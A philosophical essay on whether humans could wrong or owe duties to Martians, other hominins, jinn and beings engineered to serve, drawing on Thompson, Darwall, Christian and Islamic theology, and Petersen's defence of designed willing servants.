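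Hume thought that justice is a practice people learn, as they learn a language or a game. This easily explains the agreement, because both parties get their ideas from the same practice. But then nobody can wrong a person who stands outside it. Sympathy may lead people to protect outsiders, but it may also lead them to kill some. Thompson imagines conquerors who, out of the deepest sympathy, kill a few stubborn outsiders so that the rest can enjoy more advanced customs. He thinks a just person could not bear this, because she sees each outsider as someone she would wrong by killing. He therefore rejects Hume's theory as immoral, though he admits it may be the only one we can make sense of.

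For Aristotle, and more recently for Philippa Foot, justice is part of being a sound human. Humans normally come to see that they owe things to others, just as they normally develop hands, so their shared nature explains why any two of them tend to have matching thoughts about what they owe each other. Followers of Aristotle have to explain how humans know what they owe. Thompson's example is Stalin's order to shoot the blind wandering minstrels of Ukraine. We know that Stalin wronged every one of them, but we did not learn this by studying our species, the way we learned what the liver does. Martian anthropologists might discover what humans owe each other through fieldwork, but humans seem to know it without such study. Another problem is that the view leaves out Martians and twin humans.

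Kant's theory allows rational members of different species to wrong each other, since it covers all rational beings. But reason could arise separately on Earth and on Mars, as eyes arose several times on Earth, and some rational species might never form the idea of owing something to others. Limiting the theory to species that have the idea does not solve the problem, because two species could have separate ideas that merely match. Nor can we limit it to beings who share *this very idea*, because we would still have to discover who they are.

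Kant's answer, as Thompson reads him, is that a single practical reason is at work in every rational being, as one Platonic Form is present in many things. A human's thought and a Martian's would then have the same source. If some Martians showed no sense of duty, we would have to assume that something was blocking it and try to bring it out. Thompson says that he can oppose this only with "a mild naturalism", a preference for explaining thoughts by ordinary causes such as upbringing and descent. He objects more sharply to philosophers who keep Kant's morality but drop his metaphysics. On their view, rational beings are like the Hebrew households, each under a separate law that happens to have the same content.

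The paper ends without a solution. Thompson thinks each theory faces an objection that can easily seem decisive. Our moral convictions conflict with our views about what exists, and he finds it hard to say which we should give up.

### Whether other virtues could protect Martians

Thompson offers the follower of Aristotle a defence. He says the history of the twentieth century has established that a human who kills another human for a beautiful cause wrongs the victim. But we have only intuitions about Martians, and these concern science fiction cases that are very difficult to think about. They may really be intuitions about virtues other than justice, in which case someone who shot a peaceful Martian might be cruel but not unjust.

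This would still leave Martians with some moral status. Delon (2023), in *Relational nonhuman personhood*, points out that we can have a duty because of a being itself without owing that duty to it. So we could have a duty to spare Martians for their own sake without owing them anything.

But the protection might be weak. Kindness would allow a human to kill one Martian to save five others with its organs, which is the sort of result that led Thompson to reject Hume. A follower of Aristotle would need a virtue that forbids such killings as firmly as justice does. A rule like the households' commandment would be firm enough, but it would still lack something.

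Darwall's *Bipolar Obligation* (2013) helps to show what it is to wrong someone. Only a victim can forgive the person who wronged her. An apology has to be addressed to her, so she has not received one if she finds an expression of regret in the offender's diary. She can also consent to treatment that would otherwise wrong her. If humans owed Martians nothing, a Martian's refusal to let a human surgeon examine her antennae would only express what she wanted. The surgeon might have good reason to respect her wishes, but she would have no authority over what he did to her.

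The defence is also much less convincing for twin humans. Tentacled Martians may be hard to think about, but a twin human is easy to imagine because she is exactly like the people we know. If killing Sylvia for her organs would wrong her, it is very hard to believe that killing her exact double would not wrong the double.

### Whether agreement needs a common source

The story of the Lombards is persuasive because people make contract law, so nobody has a duty under Lombard law until that law exists. The duty not to kill may not depend on people making a law.

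Suppose a human and a Martian each work out that 7 is a prime number. Although they had no common teacher, they have the same thought because both have recognised the same fact. If it is a fact that killing the explorer would wrong him, both could recognise that too.

Thompson would resist this comparison. A lake can exist before anyone notices it, but he holds that an order of right comes into existence together with the thoughts of the people it joins. The puzzle depends on this premise, and his clearest examples come from law, games and etiquette, all human inventions. Someone who believes that moral claims exist whether or not anybody grasps them has little reason to accept the premise.

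His own story can also count against him. Suppose the Schlombard hands over ten sheep, and the Lombard then discovers the mistake and keeps them without paying. The Lombard has broken no contract, yet he seems to have wronged the Schlombard. A follower of Aristotle can explain this, since both men are human. But if we replace the Schlombard with a twin human, that explanation no longer works, though the wrong seems just as clear.

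Reason might be the common source, even without Kant's metaphysics. If humans and Martians use the same rules of logic, either agreement about logic needs no common source or reason itself provides one. A Kantian could say the same about justice. But a purely self-interested being seems able to reason without admitting that it owes anyone anything, whereas nobody can reason without some logic. The Kantian therefore has to show that such a being is making a mistake. Schaab (2023), in *Second-Personal Approaches to Moral Obligation*, complains that Thompson rejects the Kantian proposal without argument, and thinks much more could be said for and against it.

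Evolution is a less promising source. Natural selection may lead cooperative species to similar principles, but this would not satisfy Thompson, because the Lombards and the Schlombards would still have two laws even if life in the mountains had led them to adopt the same rules.

A requirement of a common source also doesn't clearly draw the line between species. Many biologists class Neanderthals as a separate species from ours, but the two shared ancestors. If those ancestors already thought of themselves as owing things to one another, both species inherited the idea from one source, and their members could perhaps have wronged each other. A common ancestor that had no such thoughts would not meet the requirement. Humans and Martians might both descend from a microbe that travelled on a meteorite, but humans and rats would then share that ancestor too.

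In a footnote, Thompson considers a common source other than an ancestor. If God had peopled several planets from a single divine idea, we might say that all the inhabitants shared one life form. Whether the explorer could wrong the twin human would then depend on something neither could discover by examining or talking to the other. This makes the requirement harder to believe, since the explorer could see that he should not cheat his companion even if he did not know how the planet was populated.

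### A practice that begins after contact

Thompson accepts that different species could come to share a practice that binds them to one another. The Roman law of peoples is a useful model because it joined people who otherwise had no law in common. He supposes that it arose from the needs of trade. If humans and Martians traded for long enough, they might set up common courts, and a human merchant who cheated a Martian would then wrong her under a law they shared.

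It is harder to see how the practice would begin. A treaty, the obvious first step, consists of promises, and Darwall argues that people can make promises only if they already have some duties and some authority towards each other. If he is right, two species with no common order could not create one by promising, just as the two men in the Alps could not make a contract.

Hume argued that a convention can grow without any promise, as when two people rowing a boat fall into a rhythm. Humans and Martians might leave each other's crops alone for a few seasons, come to rely on this, and only later start to talk about rights.

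Such a practice would take time to develop. On this view, a human crew that shot the first Martians it saw would wrong nobody, while a crew that did the same fifty years later might wrong every victim. Yet the earlier Martians would have had the same minds and wanted just as much to live. Even after the practice developed, a Martian colony that never took part in the trade would remain unprotected. A shared practice is therefore a good explanation of duties such as paying for grain, but a poor explanation of the duty not to kill.

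### Directed duties without shared thoughts

Stroud, in *Relational Wrongs and the Demands of Justice*, says that the grounds for holding that an act wrongs someone remain unclear, and asks whether such wrongs reflect relationships in any robust sense. A human and a Martian who have just met have no ordinary relationship. On several accounts of directed duty, they could still wrong each other, because these accounts do not require the parties to share a way of thinking.

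Thompson quotes Joseph Raz's definition of a right at the start of his paper. Roughly, someone has a right if her interests are a sufficient reason to hold another person to a duty. On this definition, a Martian's interest in staying alive could give her a right against a human she had never met. Frances Kamm doubts that such definitions capture what it is to owe someone something. If I have a duty to help you by praying for your recovery, your interest in recovering explains the duty, but you may have no right to my prayers. Thompson suspects that Raz's definition works only if we read it as already containing the idea of owing.

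R. Jay Wallace holds that we have claims on one another simply as persons. According to Schaab, Wallace bases these claims on our membership of a "notional community" of beings who are equally real and whose interests are no less significant than ours. Nobody has to join this community or know about it, so a Martian would belong to it before anyone on Earth had heard of her. She and a human could therefore wrong each other when they first met.

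Schaab objects that this approach treats claims as a basic part of moral reality and does not explain why they make an action obligatory. Ariel Zylberman, who takes a similar view, borrows Thompson's point that a person can be the *victim* of wrongdoing and not just its occasion. Schaab replies that this point is hard to use once claims no longer depend on how people think of each other. The objection is reasonable, but it shows that the explanation is incomplete, not that Martians lack claims. Thompson's requirement explains directed duties more fully, but on the theories of Hume and Aristotle it implies that killing a twin human at first meeting would not wrong her. Many people will see that result as a reason to doubt the requirement.

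Darwall explains directed duties by the authority of the person to whom we owe them. If a human steps on a Martian's tentacle, only the Martian has the authority to tell him to move, demand an apology, or let the matter go. Everyone in the moral community, including the offender, has a different authority to blame him for acting wrongly. The difference is like that between a private lawsuit, which only the injured party can bring, and a criminal case, which the state can bring whatever the victim wants. *Why Obligations Can’t Be Bipolar (Directed) All the Way Down* applies the distinction to promises, since a person who breaks one normally wrongs the person she promised and also simply does wrong.

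On this account, Martians who can make demands and respond to them seem to qualify as members of the moral community. According to Schaab, Darwall's moral community is an ideal, like Kant's realm of ends, rather than an actual group of humans, so Martians could belong to it before any contact with humans. A Martian bystander could even blame one human for cheating another.

Martians who never resented anything would be a harder case, because Darwall connects the victim's special authority with resentment. Schaab reports Simon May's objection that to resent someone is already to believe that he has wronged you. If May is right, resentment cannot explain what wronging is, and we have no reason to think that a species without resentment cannot be wronged. Darwall says that nothing in the concept of a directed duty limits it to beings who have duties in return, and that we might owe things to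 animals and very young children.

Delon argues that we owe things to many animals, and counts anyone to whom we have directed duties as a person. He adopts Henry Richardson's definition of the moral community as the open-ended set of all persons who can wrong *or* be wronged by one another. Because of the "or", a cat can belong even though it cannot wrong anyone. Richardson thinks any definition that ruled out nonhuman persons in advance would be defective.

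Delon also holds that persons and their communities depend on each other. He suggests that some animals, such as whales and elephants, may have social institutions in which even members without the usual capacities count as persons. If so, he suggests, these animals would be persons in our community too. An impaired Martian would presumably qualify in the same way. Membership of a Martian community does not obviously give anyone a claim on humans, but Delon also bases claims on interests, and a Martian's community would affect what she needs to live well.

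If a being can be wronged without understanding duty, one intelligent species could wrong another that could not wrong it in return. Suppose Martians suffer and make plans but cannot understand the idea of owing anything to anyone. Thompson's premise implies that neither species could wrong the other. On Delon's view, humans who enslaved these Martians would wrong them, but Martians who enslaved humans might not wrong us, just as a cat does not wrong its owner by scratching them.

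## Religious accounts of standing by appointment

Some Christian and Muslim thinkers believe that God appointed humans to an office. Two lawyers may know the law equally well, but if the government appoints only one of them as a judge, only her rulings bind anyone. Examining their minds would not show which one is the judge. Likewise, on this view, a Martian might match humans in every ability, including reasoning and governing, without holding that office.

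It is easy to confuse three questions about such a Martian:

- *Worth:* Does it have moral status, and if so, is its status as high as a human's?
- *Office:* Has God given it a task or an authority, such as ruling a planet on God's behalf?
- *Accountability:* Does it have duties for which God will hold it responsible?

A lawyer who has not been appointed as a judge matters as much as a judge does and has to obey the same laws. To conclude that an unappointed Martian matters less than a human, we would also have to assume that worth comes from holding an office.

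A divine appointment might meet the impartiality condition on moral status better than loyalty to one's species does. If God has authority over every rational being, Martians too would have a reason to respect those whom God appointed. But moral status also requires that others have reasons to respect the being for its own sake. A host country protects a foreign ambassador largely out of respect for the country that sent her, and that country can waive her immunity. If Martians had to respect humans only because God had appointed them, their reason would also concern God more than humans. A believer could answer that God cares about humans for their own sake, but then that care, rather than the appointment, would explain why humans matter.

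### Augustine's monstrous races

In *The City of God*, written in the early fifth century, Augustine asked whether certain "monstrous races" in the histories of his time could have descended from Adam. Some supposedly had one eye in the middle of the forehead, and others had no head, with eyes in their shoulders. The Sciopods had a single leg and lay on their backs in hot weather, shading themselves with their feet. The Cynocephali had dogs' heads and barked.

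Augustine did not think Christians had to believe these stories. But he argued that a strange body would not show that a people was unrelated to us:

1. A human is a rational, mortal animal.
2. Human parents sometimes have children with very unusual bodies. Augustine knew of a man with crescent-shaped hands and only two fingers on each, and of another with two heads, two chests and four hands.
3. Nobody denies that these individuals descend from Adam.
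4. So if a whole people looks just as strange but consists of rational, mortal animals, it descends from Adam too.

Augustine concluded that either the stories of monstrous races are false, or the creatures are not human, or they are human and descend from Adam. He thought the barking of the Cynocephali, a dog-headed race, suggested that they were beasts.

Augustine identifies humans by their reason, then infers that they descend from Adam because he believes all humans do. A Martian would fit none of his three possibilities, since it is a rational, mortal animal not descended from Adam. He would have to either call it human and give up the claim that every human descends from Adam, or keep that claim and change his definition of "human". Oderberg, who counts any rational animal as human, would keep the definition.

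Descent from Adam mattered to Augustine partly because he believed that Adam's descendants inherit his sin and need Christ to save them. This belief concerns what humans have to answer for, and it does not make them worth more than a species with no such inheritance. Augustine also warned against judging a being by its looks, writing that someone who cannot see the whole of creation may take offence at a part of it without seeing what balances it.

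### Three readings of the image of God

In Genesis 1, God creates humans in God's image and likeness. Theologians have understood the image in three main ways, and whether Martians or severely impaired humans bear it depends on the interpretation.

| The image of God is | Would a rational Martian have it? | Would a severely impaired human have it? |
|---|---|---|
| A capacity, such as reason and free will | Yes | Only if an injury or illness can block the capacity without removing it |
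| A function, such as representing God to other creatures | Only if God gave Martians this function | Yes, if God gave it to the whole species; doubtful, if each member has to perform it |
| A relationship with God | Only if God has this relationship with Martians | Yes, if God has it with every human |

The capacity reading has the longest history. The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas held that only things with an intellect are in God's image. The theologian Dylan Belton reports in *Hominins, Apes, and the Imago Dei*, an essay for Church Life Journal, that many theologians now prefer to explain the image by function, relationship or Christ, partly because the capacity reading seems to imply that people with cognitive disabilities resemble God less than others do. Defenders can reply, like Lee and George, that an impaired human still has a rational nature.

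On the capacity reading, a Martian who matched us in reason and will would have the image of God whether or not God had appointed it to anything. Appointment matters only on the other two readings.

### Election and the extinct hominins

In *Chosen by God*, Moritz (2012) combines functional and relational accounts of the image of God. He argues that no passage in the Bible identifies the image with a trait that humans have and animals lack. Even the Hebrew word *nephesh*, often translated as "soul", applies to animals as well as humans in Genesis.

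He also argues from prehistory. Hominins are the members of the human branch of the evolutionary tree. Moritz (2020), in *Are Hominins Special?*, points out that several extinct hominin species had language, technology and culture, and that some of them lived at the same time as early modern humans. They included the Neanderthals, who are a real case of what philosophers use Martians to imagine, although they shared ancestors with us. We can set out the argument in four steps:

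1. Suppose that the image of God is a capacity, such as reason or language.
2. Humans are the only animals that bear the image.
3. But other hominins also had these capacities.
4. So the image is not such a capacity.

Moritz proposes that the image of God is an *election*, meaning God's choice of a people for a task at some point in history. He distinguishes this from the Protestant Reformers' doctrine of election, which is about the final fate of individual souls. His model is God's choice of Abraham's family, which did not differ fundamentally from other families before God chose it. On Moritz's view, humans likewise did not differ fundamentally from other animals before God chose them. Their task is to represent God to the rest of creation and to uphold God's justice there.

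Election covers a whole lineage. Adam passes his likeness to his son Seth, and small children and people with mental disabilities are fully in God's image even if they cannot reason or speak.

Moritz stresses that God elects people for service, not for privilege. Israel's king, for example, had to protect the poor and the weak. God chose Israel without rejecting other nations, which were supposed to benefit from the choice. Similarly, God's choice of humans does not show a lack of concern for other animals. God also holds the chosen more accountable, and may drive them from their land if they break his commandments.

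On this account, a Neanderthal woman could have matched her human neighbours in every ability without sharing their office. Suppose she had a child with one of them, as some Neanderthals did. Election follows descent, so the child would presumably hold the office though its mother did not. If worth came from the office, killing the mother would be less serious than killing the child, even if they were alike in every other way that might matter, and that is very hard to believe.

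Moritz can avoid this result by saying that the image of God is only an office. But he also writes that any dignity humans have is a gift of God's grace. If the gift is election, Neanderthals did not have that dignity. If the gift is God's love for creatures in general, Neanderthals may have had it, and Martians may have it too.

### Defences of the capacity reading

Belton describes four ways of responding to the evidence about hominins. One is to accept Moritz's conclusion and give up the capacity reading. The other three reject a premise:

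- Humans might differ in kind from every other hominin, so that premise 3 is false. Many anthropologists think that only our species used symbols fully, and cave paintings and figurines had become common by about 50,000 years ago.
- Humans might have had more of the same capacities, and only they might have had enough of them. But then we need to know why a species that made tools and buried its dead did not have enough.
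- Other hominins might have borne the image too, so that premise 2 is false. Belton finds no contradiction in this, but he thinks it is difficult to reconcile with scripture and tradition. It also means that whole species in God's image have died out.

The evidence for a difference in kind is weak. Some objects that may be symbolic are about 400,000 years old, and others may have perished. A lack of art does not show a lack of ability, as with Warren's aliens. Belton takes this point from the philosopher Kim Sterelny and illustrates it with calculus. People can do calculus only in a society that supports it, and nobody thinks that humans became a new kind of being when they invented it.

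The simplest response is to give up premise 2. The hominins then bore the image as well as humans, so their existence is no objection to identifying the image with reason. This response also suits anyone who thinks Martians would matter as much as humans, because both species would bear the image on the same grounds.

Belton doubts that theologians can explain the image of God without appealing to capacities. Those who reject the capacity reading often still assume that humans have something distinctive, such as an unusually social nature. Otherwise they would have to say that the image depends only on God's choice.

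An office does seem to require abilities in at least some of its holders. Caligula reportedly planned to make his horse a consul, but the horse could not have done the job. Moritz allows for this, since he thinks God used capacities that humans shared with other creatures. So abilities may be necessary for the office but not sufficient, just as a judge needs certain abilities but must also be appointed.

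### Sharing the image

Some believers may worry that humans would lose their special place if Martians also bore God's image. The theologian Andrew Davison responds in *Human Uniqueness* by distinguishing two meanings of "unique", which are "distinct" and "better". The platypus and the spiny anteaters are unique among mammals in laying eggs, which makes them distinct but no better. A species does not become less distinct because another is distinct in a different way.

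Davison draws on Aquinas, who thought that all creatures resemble God to some extent. Most bear only a trace of God, like a footprint, while rational creatures, including angels, bear God's image. Aquinas thought that angels generally bear the image more perfectly than humans do, though humans bear it more perfectly in some respects. So Christians who follow Aquinas already believe that another kind of being has the image, and they do not think this takes anything away from humans.

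Davison thinks other intelligent species may well exist, because some degree of intelligence has evolved separately in apes, crows and dolphins. He considers bodies more a matter of chance, so if a being's body shapes how it thinks, humans could have their own way of being intelligent without being the most intelligent species. In a later chapter, *Uniqueness and Sharing the Imago Dei* (2023), he argues that other advanced life would threaten humans' place as bearers of the image of God only if species had to compete for that place, and that they do not.

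This is convincing if the image is a capacity, since one being's ability to reason doesn't reduce another's. If the image is an office, one species' appointment could exclude another's, as a ship has only one captain. But God could have appointed humans to care for the Earth and Martians to care for Mars. Their roles would conflict only if God had given one species authority over the whole universe, or if both had a claim to the same planet.

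Davison mentions that God might also have made humans special by giving only them a "spiritual awareness" that evolution does not produce. If this awareness is an ability, Martians without it do not match humans in every ability. If it makes no difference to what anyone can think or feel, it is hard to distinguish from an appointment, and we need to ask again why it would affect a being's worth.

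### Vicegerents and jinn

In the Qur'an, God tells the angels that he will place a *khalifa* on Earth, and then creates Adam. English writers usually translate the word as "vicegerent", meaning a deputy who governs for someone else. Many Muslims understand this as an office that all humans hold.

Muslims also believe in another rational species, the jinn. *Jinn in Islam*, on islam.wiki, explains that God made humans from clay, angels from light and jinn from smokeless fire. The jinn are mostly invisible to humans, but they can believe in God or refuse to. In Quran 51:56, God says that he created jinn and humans to worship him.

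Islamic law calls a being *mukallaf* if it is responsible for obeying God's commands. The Mufti of Federal Territory's Office in Malaysia concludes in *Irsyad Usul al Fiqh Series 41* that jinn are mukallaf and must follow the law Muhammad taught. Pasha quotes a Quranic verse (6:130) in which God asks jinn and humans together whether messengers came to warn them, and both admit that they did. Dorar's *The accountability of the jinn* quotes the medieval scholar Ibn al-Qayyim as saying that Muslims unanimously agree God will punish jinn who refuse to believe.

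The jinn therefore have a different origin from humans but the same basic accountability. Adam, the khalifa in the story, was not one of them, so their accountability does not depend on human descent or the office of khalifa. Some differences of kind still matter in law. The Mufti of Federal Territory's Office cites scholars who concluded, from verses about God giving people mates "from yourselves", that a person's spouse should be of the same kind.

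The Qur'an also contains an argument that origin determines rank. God orders the angels to bow down to Adam, but Iblis, or Satan, refuses, saying he is better because God made him from fire and Adam from clay. God expels him for his arrogance. A human who claimed to outrank Martians because of what God made each of them from would be reasoning as Iblis did.

### Extraterrestrials in Islamic theology

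Malik and Determann (2024), in *Islamic Theology and Extraterrestrial Life*, collect papers from a conference they organised in 2022. One contributor, David Solomon Jalajel, asks whether extraterrestrials could be moral persons in classical Sunni theology and law. According to the editors' summary, his argument has two steps:

1. Nothing in Sunni theology, doctrine or scripture rules out that God created morally responsible beings elsewhere in the universe.
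2. So if Muslims met rational beings who showed that they could make choices, they could not deny these beings' moral agency and treat them as non-persons without contradicting this belief.

Jalajel's argument has a gap, because someone could accept that God may have created responsible beings elsewhere but deny that the visitors in front of him are among them. The conclusion follows if reason and choice are good evidence of responsibility, as people ordinarily assume when dealing with human adults. Jalajel also infers worth from accountability. This seems reasonable for Martians who can make choices, but it leaves open how to treat a Martian baby, who is not responsible for anything.

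If Martians were accountable, they would presumably need to know what God required of them. Shoaib Malik, one of the editors, says in an interview with Al-Shawaf (2024), *Religion and Science … Fiction?*, that he is very open to the idea that the Qur'an or some other revelation could be meant for extraterrestrials. He expects some theologians to disagree because they think the Qur'an addresses only humans.

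In the same volume, Faisal Abdullah suggests that al-Mawardi, who died in 1058, may have been the first Muslim to discuss what human contact with intelligent beings from another "earth" would imply. Later scholars debated whether Muhammad's message extended to jinn, to angels and perhaps to other beings. One saying attributed to Muhammad mentions distant creatures who do not know that anyone disobeys God and have never heard of Adam or Iblis. Another contributor, Mohammad Mahdi Montasseri, writes that sayings of Muhammad and the Shi'i imams describe extraterrestrials who do not necessarily look like humans but are mukallaf.

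In *A Broader Perspective on "Humans"*, Ansar and Haider (2023) draw on the philosophical tradition of Twelver Shi'ism, the largest branch of Shi'i Islam. They argue that certain traits define a human being, whatever its body is made of, and that the most important is the rational ability to understand reality. They conclude that some extraterrestrials could be human in this sense. They also connect the vicegerency with the capacities that its responsibilities require. If the office follows from those capacities, a Martian who matched humans in all of them would almost certainly hold it too, which brings this account very close to a capacity account.

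### The best of creation

Muslim theologians have long debated which beings are the best of creation. In the 2024 volume, Hamza Karamali argues that other intelligent species may exist, but that humans would still rank above them. His evidence includes the vicegerency and verses saying that God honoured the children of Adam (17:70) and made everything in the heavens and on Earth serve humans (45:13). In his interview with Al-Shawaf, Malik explains that Karamali is ranking species by spiritual capacity, so a cleverer species would not necessarily outrank humans. IIUM's *Islam on Aliens* similarly describes humans as the climax of God's creation.

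The scholar Muzaffar Iqbal thinks the question is open. He points out that, in the verse about the children of Adam, God preferred them to "much" of what he had created, rather than to all of it.

Fakhr al-Din al-Razi, an influential Sunni theologian who died in 1210, argued that angels rank above humans. He had taken the opposite side in an earlier book, and most theologians of his school favoured prophets and righteous humans. In *The Sublime Objectives in Metaphysics*, he answered their main arguments:

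- God ordered the angels to bow to Adam, which seems to put Adam above them. Al-Razi thought that the order applied only to the angels who serve on Earth, because another verse implies that those nearest to God bow to him alone.
- God made Adam his deputy. Al-Razi replied that Adam's office covers only the Earth, which is tiny compared with the heavens.
- Humans have to overcome temptation and tiredness to worship God, so their worship may deserve more credit. Al-Razi compared a baker who works hard for his food with a ruler who gets it without effort. The baker's hard work does not give him the higher rank. Nor is a sickly person who struggles to stay well better off than someone who is always healthy.

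Al-Razi also gave reasons for ranking angels higher. They worship without interruption, their knowledge is free from error, and they have no bodies to distract them. He listed nineteen forces that hold back the human mind, including the five senses, digestion and anger.

Malik applies al-Razi's reasoning to extraterrestrials. Al-Razi ranked the angels near God above those who serve on Earth, so his ranking depends on a being's qualities more than on its kind. A species that knew more than humans and worshipped more constantly could in principle rank above them. Malik accepts that this is speculative, since al-Razi was not writing about extraterrestrials.

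Al-Razi's reply about the vicegerency is the most useful part of this debate for our question. A governor has authority over everyone in her province, but that does not make her better than people who live elsewhere. Karamali treats the office as evidence of a general rank. His case is stronger when he adds that God honoured humans, because honour need not be limited to a place.

Neither side's ranking determines what anyone owes a Martian. Being the best of creation could mean being the wisest, the most devoted or the closest to God. A being could excel in all these ways without having a stronger claim not to be killed, as with the morally superior species Ćirković and Katić imagine. Al-Razi ranks angels far above humans, but in the Qur'an they ask God to forgive people on Earth.

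### Whether appointment explains equal worth

Capacity accounts have trouble explaining why all humans matter equally, because capacities vary. Appointment accounts avoid this problem. A slow judge is as much a judge as a brilliant one, and God could appoint every human, including a baby who will never reason. If God chooses each human individually, the explanation also avoids the Superchimp problem.

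This advantage is real, but it depends on the premise that being chosen gives someone worth. We can test that premise by asking why God chose humans. There are at least three possible answers:

- God chose them because of some quality they have. That quality may then explain their worth without the choice, and Martians who have it should have the same worth. If the quality is reason, the problem of impaired humans also returns.
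- God chose them for no reason that concerns them. Then God could have chosen Neanderthals instead, and human babies would have lacked the worth they have now, although nothing about the babies themselves would have been different.
- God chose them out of love. This is the most attractive answer, and Moritz calls the choice a mysterious act of love and grace. But love can explain worth without an office. A parent who asks one child to look after the others does not love the others less.

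God's love explains equal worth among humans better than an appointment does, at least for those who believe in God. It covers babies and impaired humans because it does not depend on anyone's ability to do a job. But it gives no reason to exclude Martians unless God loves humans more, and God's choosing humans to serve others is poor evidence of that.

An appointment is also difficult to verify. Humans could observe that Martians reason and suffer, but not whether God had chosen them. Martians might have their own scripture, in which God chose them to govern the universe. Humans who relied on human scripture to rank Martians lower would have to explain why Martians should not use theirs to rank humans lower. People who do not believe in God would have no reason to accept either claim, so this explanation of human equality could not persuade everyone who is expected to treat humans as equals.

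### Whether appointment permits worse treatment

An office permits some unequal treatment. A judge, unlike a private citizen, may send someone to prison. In the Qur'an (34:12–13), jinn work for King Solomon by God's permission, building whatever he wants. If God made humans his deputies on Earth, they might have the final say over whether Martian visitors could drain a lake or settle in a forest.

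But this authority would extend only as far as the task it came from. A judge may not rob people who are not judges, and an official charged with protecting the weak would fail in her office if she abused them. On Moritz's account, humans who exploited Martians because God had not chosen Martians would be breaking the terms on which God chose humans. Solomon's example is also narrow, because God gave that permission to a particular king. It would not entitle other humans to enslave jinn, let alone Martians.

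The verse Karamali cites, about everything in the heavens serving humans, seems more dangerous because Martians live in the heavens, and someone could read it as permission to use them as we use cattle. But that reading would also let humans treat jinn and angels as livestock, which would fit badly with the rest of the Qur'an. Karamali's own conclusion is about rank, and a believer can accept it while agreeing with Jalajel that nobody may treat responsible aliens as non-persons.

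The office might even restrict humans more than Martians. Malik asks whether people who colonised Mars would exceed their authority if God made them deputies only on Earth. A human governor on Mars would then be like a judge outside the country where she was appointed. She would still have her training and her worth as a person, but the Martians would not have to obey her.

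## Roles assigned by makers and by law

Human makers can write down what they made something for, so their purposes are easier to check than God's. Suppose a company engineers a species called Helpers, who think as well as humans do and love to cook, clean and look after people. The company's files record that it made them to serve. This purpose might lower the Helpers' moral status, give them a duty to serve, or do neither. Whether it was wrong to make them is a separate question.

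Most philosophers who discuss such beings are writing about artificial minds, but many of their arguments apply to any being made for a purpose, including Helpers.

### Aristotle's natural slave

Aristotle's defence of slavery in the first book of the *Politics* depends on the claim that natural slaves can follow another person's reasoning but cannot deliberate themselves. He concludes that slavery benefits both them and their masters. He also accepts that some actual slaves, such as captives taken in war, might be slaves only by law.

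Helpers can deliberate as well as their makers, so this argument does not apply to them. By Aristotle's standard, they would be slaves only by law. Their contentment makes no difference, because someone can enjoy working for a master and still be able to manage without one.

A follower of Aristotle might appeal instead to a being's *telos*, its defining purpose. Schwitzgebel and Garza doubt that an Aristotelian must say that a made being's telos differs from a human's. They find the idea unattractive anyway, unless some psychological or social difference comes with it. Aristotle also held that a living thing's telos belongs to its own nature, whereas the company's files record only what the company wanted.

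### Whether a maker's purpose lowers moral status

Petersen's *Designing People to Serve* answers an argument, which he finds in Steve Torrance's work, that a being whose function comes from someone else's design has no function of its own and so cannot be a person. Petersen replies that if God had designed humans, the argument would imply that humans are not persons. It would be very odd if our moral status depended on whether evolution or God had produced us. He also points out that although humans bred Labradors to enjoy fetching, the dogs themselves want to fetch, and fetching is part of a good life for them.

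Another argument is that Helpers owe their makers their existence. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a robot that costs its owner $10 a month to run. The owner would rather spend the money on a magazine and tells the robot to be grateful for the time it has had. They compare the owner to Ana and Vijay, a couple who have a child on the understanding that they will support him only as long as they like. When he turns nine, they decide to buy a boat instead, and they kill him painlessly. He had a happy life and would not otherwise have existed, but his parents still murdered him.

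Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that a maker owes a being more because it made that being. A maker resembles a parent or a god, and should either support the new being or send it into the world with a fair chance of a good life. A maker who can choose the being's temperament also has a duty not to doom it to pointless misery. But these extra duties bind only the makers, so they do not give Helpers a higher moral status than humans.

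### Whether a role creates a duty to serve

Some roles create duties. A doctor has to keep her patients' secrets, and a parent has to feed his child. Like a judge's office, these roles don't change how much anyone matters. Doctors also agree to their role and can resign from it, and most parents did something they knew might produce a child, whereas helpers did nothing to take on their role.

Suppose two farmers have a daughter so that someone will take over the farm. She may owe them gratitude, but hardly anyone would say she wrongs them by becoming a dentist. A Helper who grows tired of cooking seems to be in the same position. If she then takes a job as a nurse, she acquires a nurse's duties, just as a human would.

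Even Petersen, who defends making willing servants, says it would be wrong to force them to continue if they changed their minds. His view implies that a servant's purpose places a duty on the maker rather than the servant. If people gave up wearing clothes, for example, he says we would have to provide servants who loved doing laundry with some unnecessarily dirty clothes.

### Petersen's defence of willing servants

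Petersen imagines a machine called the Person-o-Matic, which can build a person out of flesh or metal and give that person almost any inborn desires. He starts with cases that seem harmless and moves gradually towards servants:

1. We may use the machine to make an ordinary baby from two people's DNA, since this is not very different from in vitro fertilisation.
2. We may give the baby a stronger liking than usual for vegetables or mathematics. Parents already try to do this through upbringing.
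3. We may make someone whose greatest pleasure is helping people in general.
4. So we may also make someone whose greatest pleasure is washing clothes or looking after two particular children.

To show that such people would be free, Petersen supposes that natural selection eventually produces humans born with a passion for art or science, and that the machine could make an exact duplicate of one of them today. He thinks it would be strange if the evolved person were free and the duplicate were not. He then argues that if a designed sculptor is free, so is a designed launderer with an equally strong desire to do laundry.

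Kant's followers object to treating a person merely as a means. Petersen answers that a launderer who loves laundry is pursuing her own ends as well as ours. Others may say that her life would be unfulfilling, but Petersen replies that she might try both laundry and Shakespeare and prefer laundry.

Petersen also argues that making the launderer instead of a sculptor would not wrong the launderer, because the sculptor, with such different desires, would have been somebody else. Philosophers call this the *non-identity problem*. He accepts that choosing the less fulfilling life might still be worse, since it would produce less well-being overall. But if we can make both, adding the launderer only adds another life worth living. If it were wrong to add good lives that fall short of the best, he says, most people should not have children.

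Petersen thinks it would be wrong to design someone who craved killing or dangerous work, or whose life would predictably be miserable. He admits that something about his conclusion still feels "ethically fishy", but he distrusts the feeling because people's gut reactions to unfamiliar beings have often been wrong.

The argument is weakest at its last step. Parents who want their child to like vegetables are usually thinking of the child's health, while a company that designs someone to love laundry is thinking of its customers. Petersen treats the two cases alike because the desires are strong and inborn in both, but his critics deny that this is all that matters.

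### Self-respect

In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) discuss a talking cow from a Douglas Adams novel that wants diners to eat it and is offended when one of them orders a salad. The cow matters as much as the diners do, yet it values its life less than their dinner. Schwitzgebel and Garza think it fails in its duties to itself, but they blame its makers. They conclude that a being with human-level moral status should have a proper sense of its own worth.

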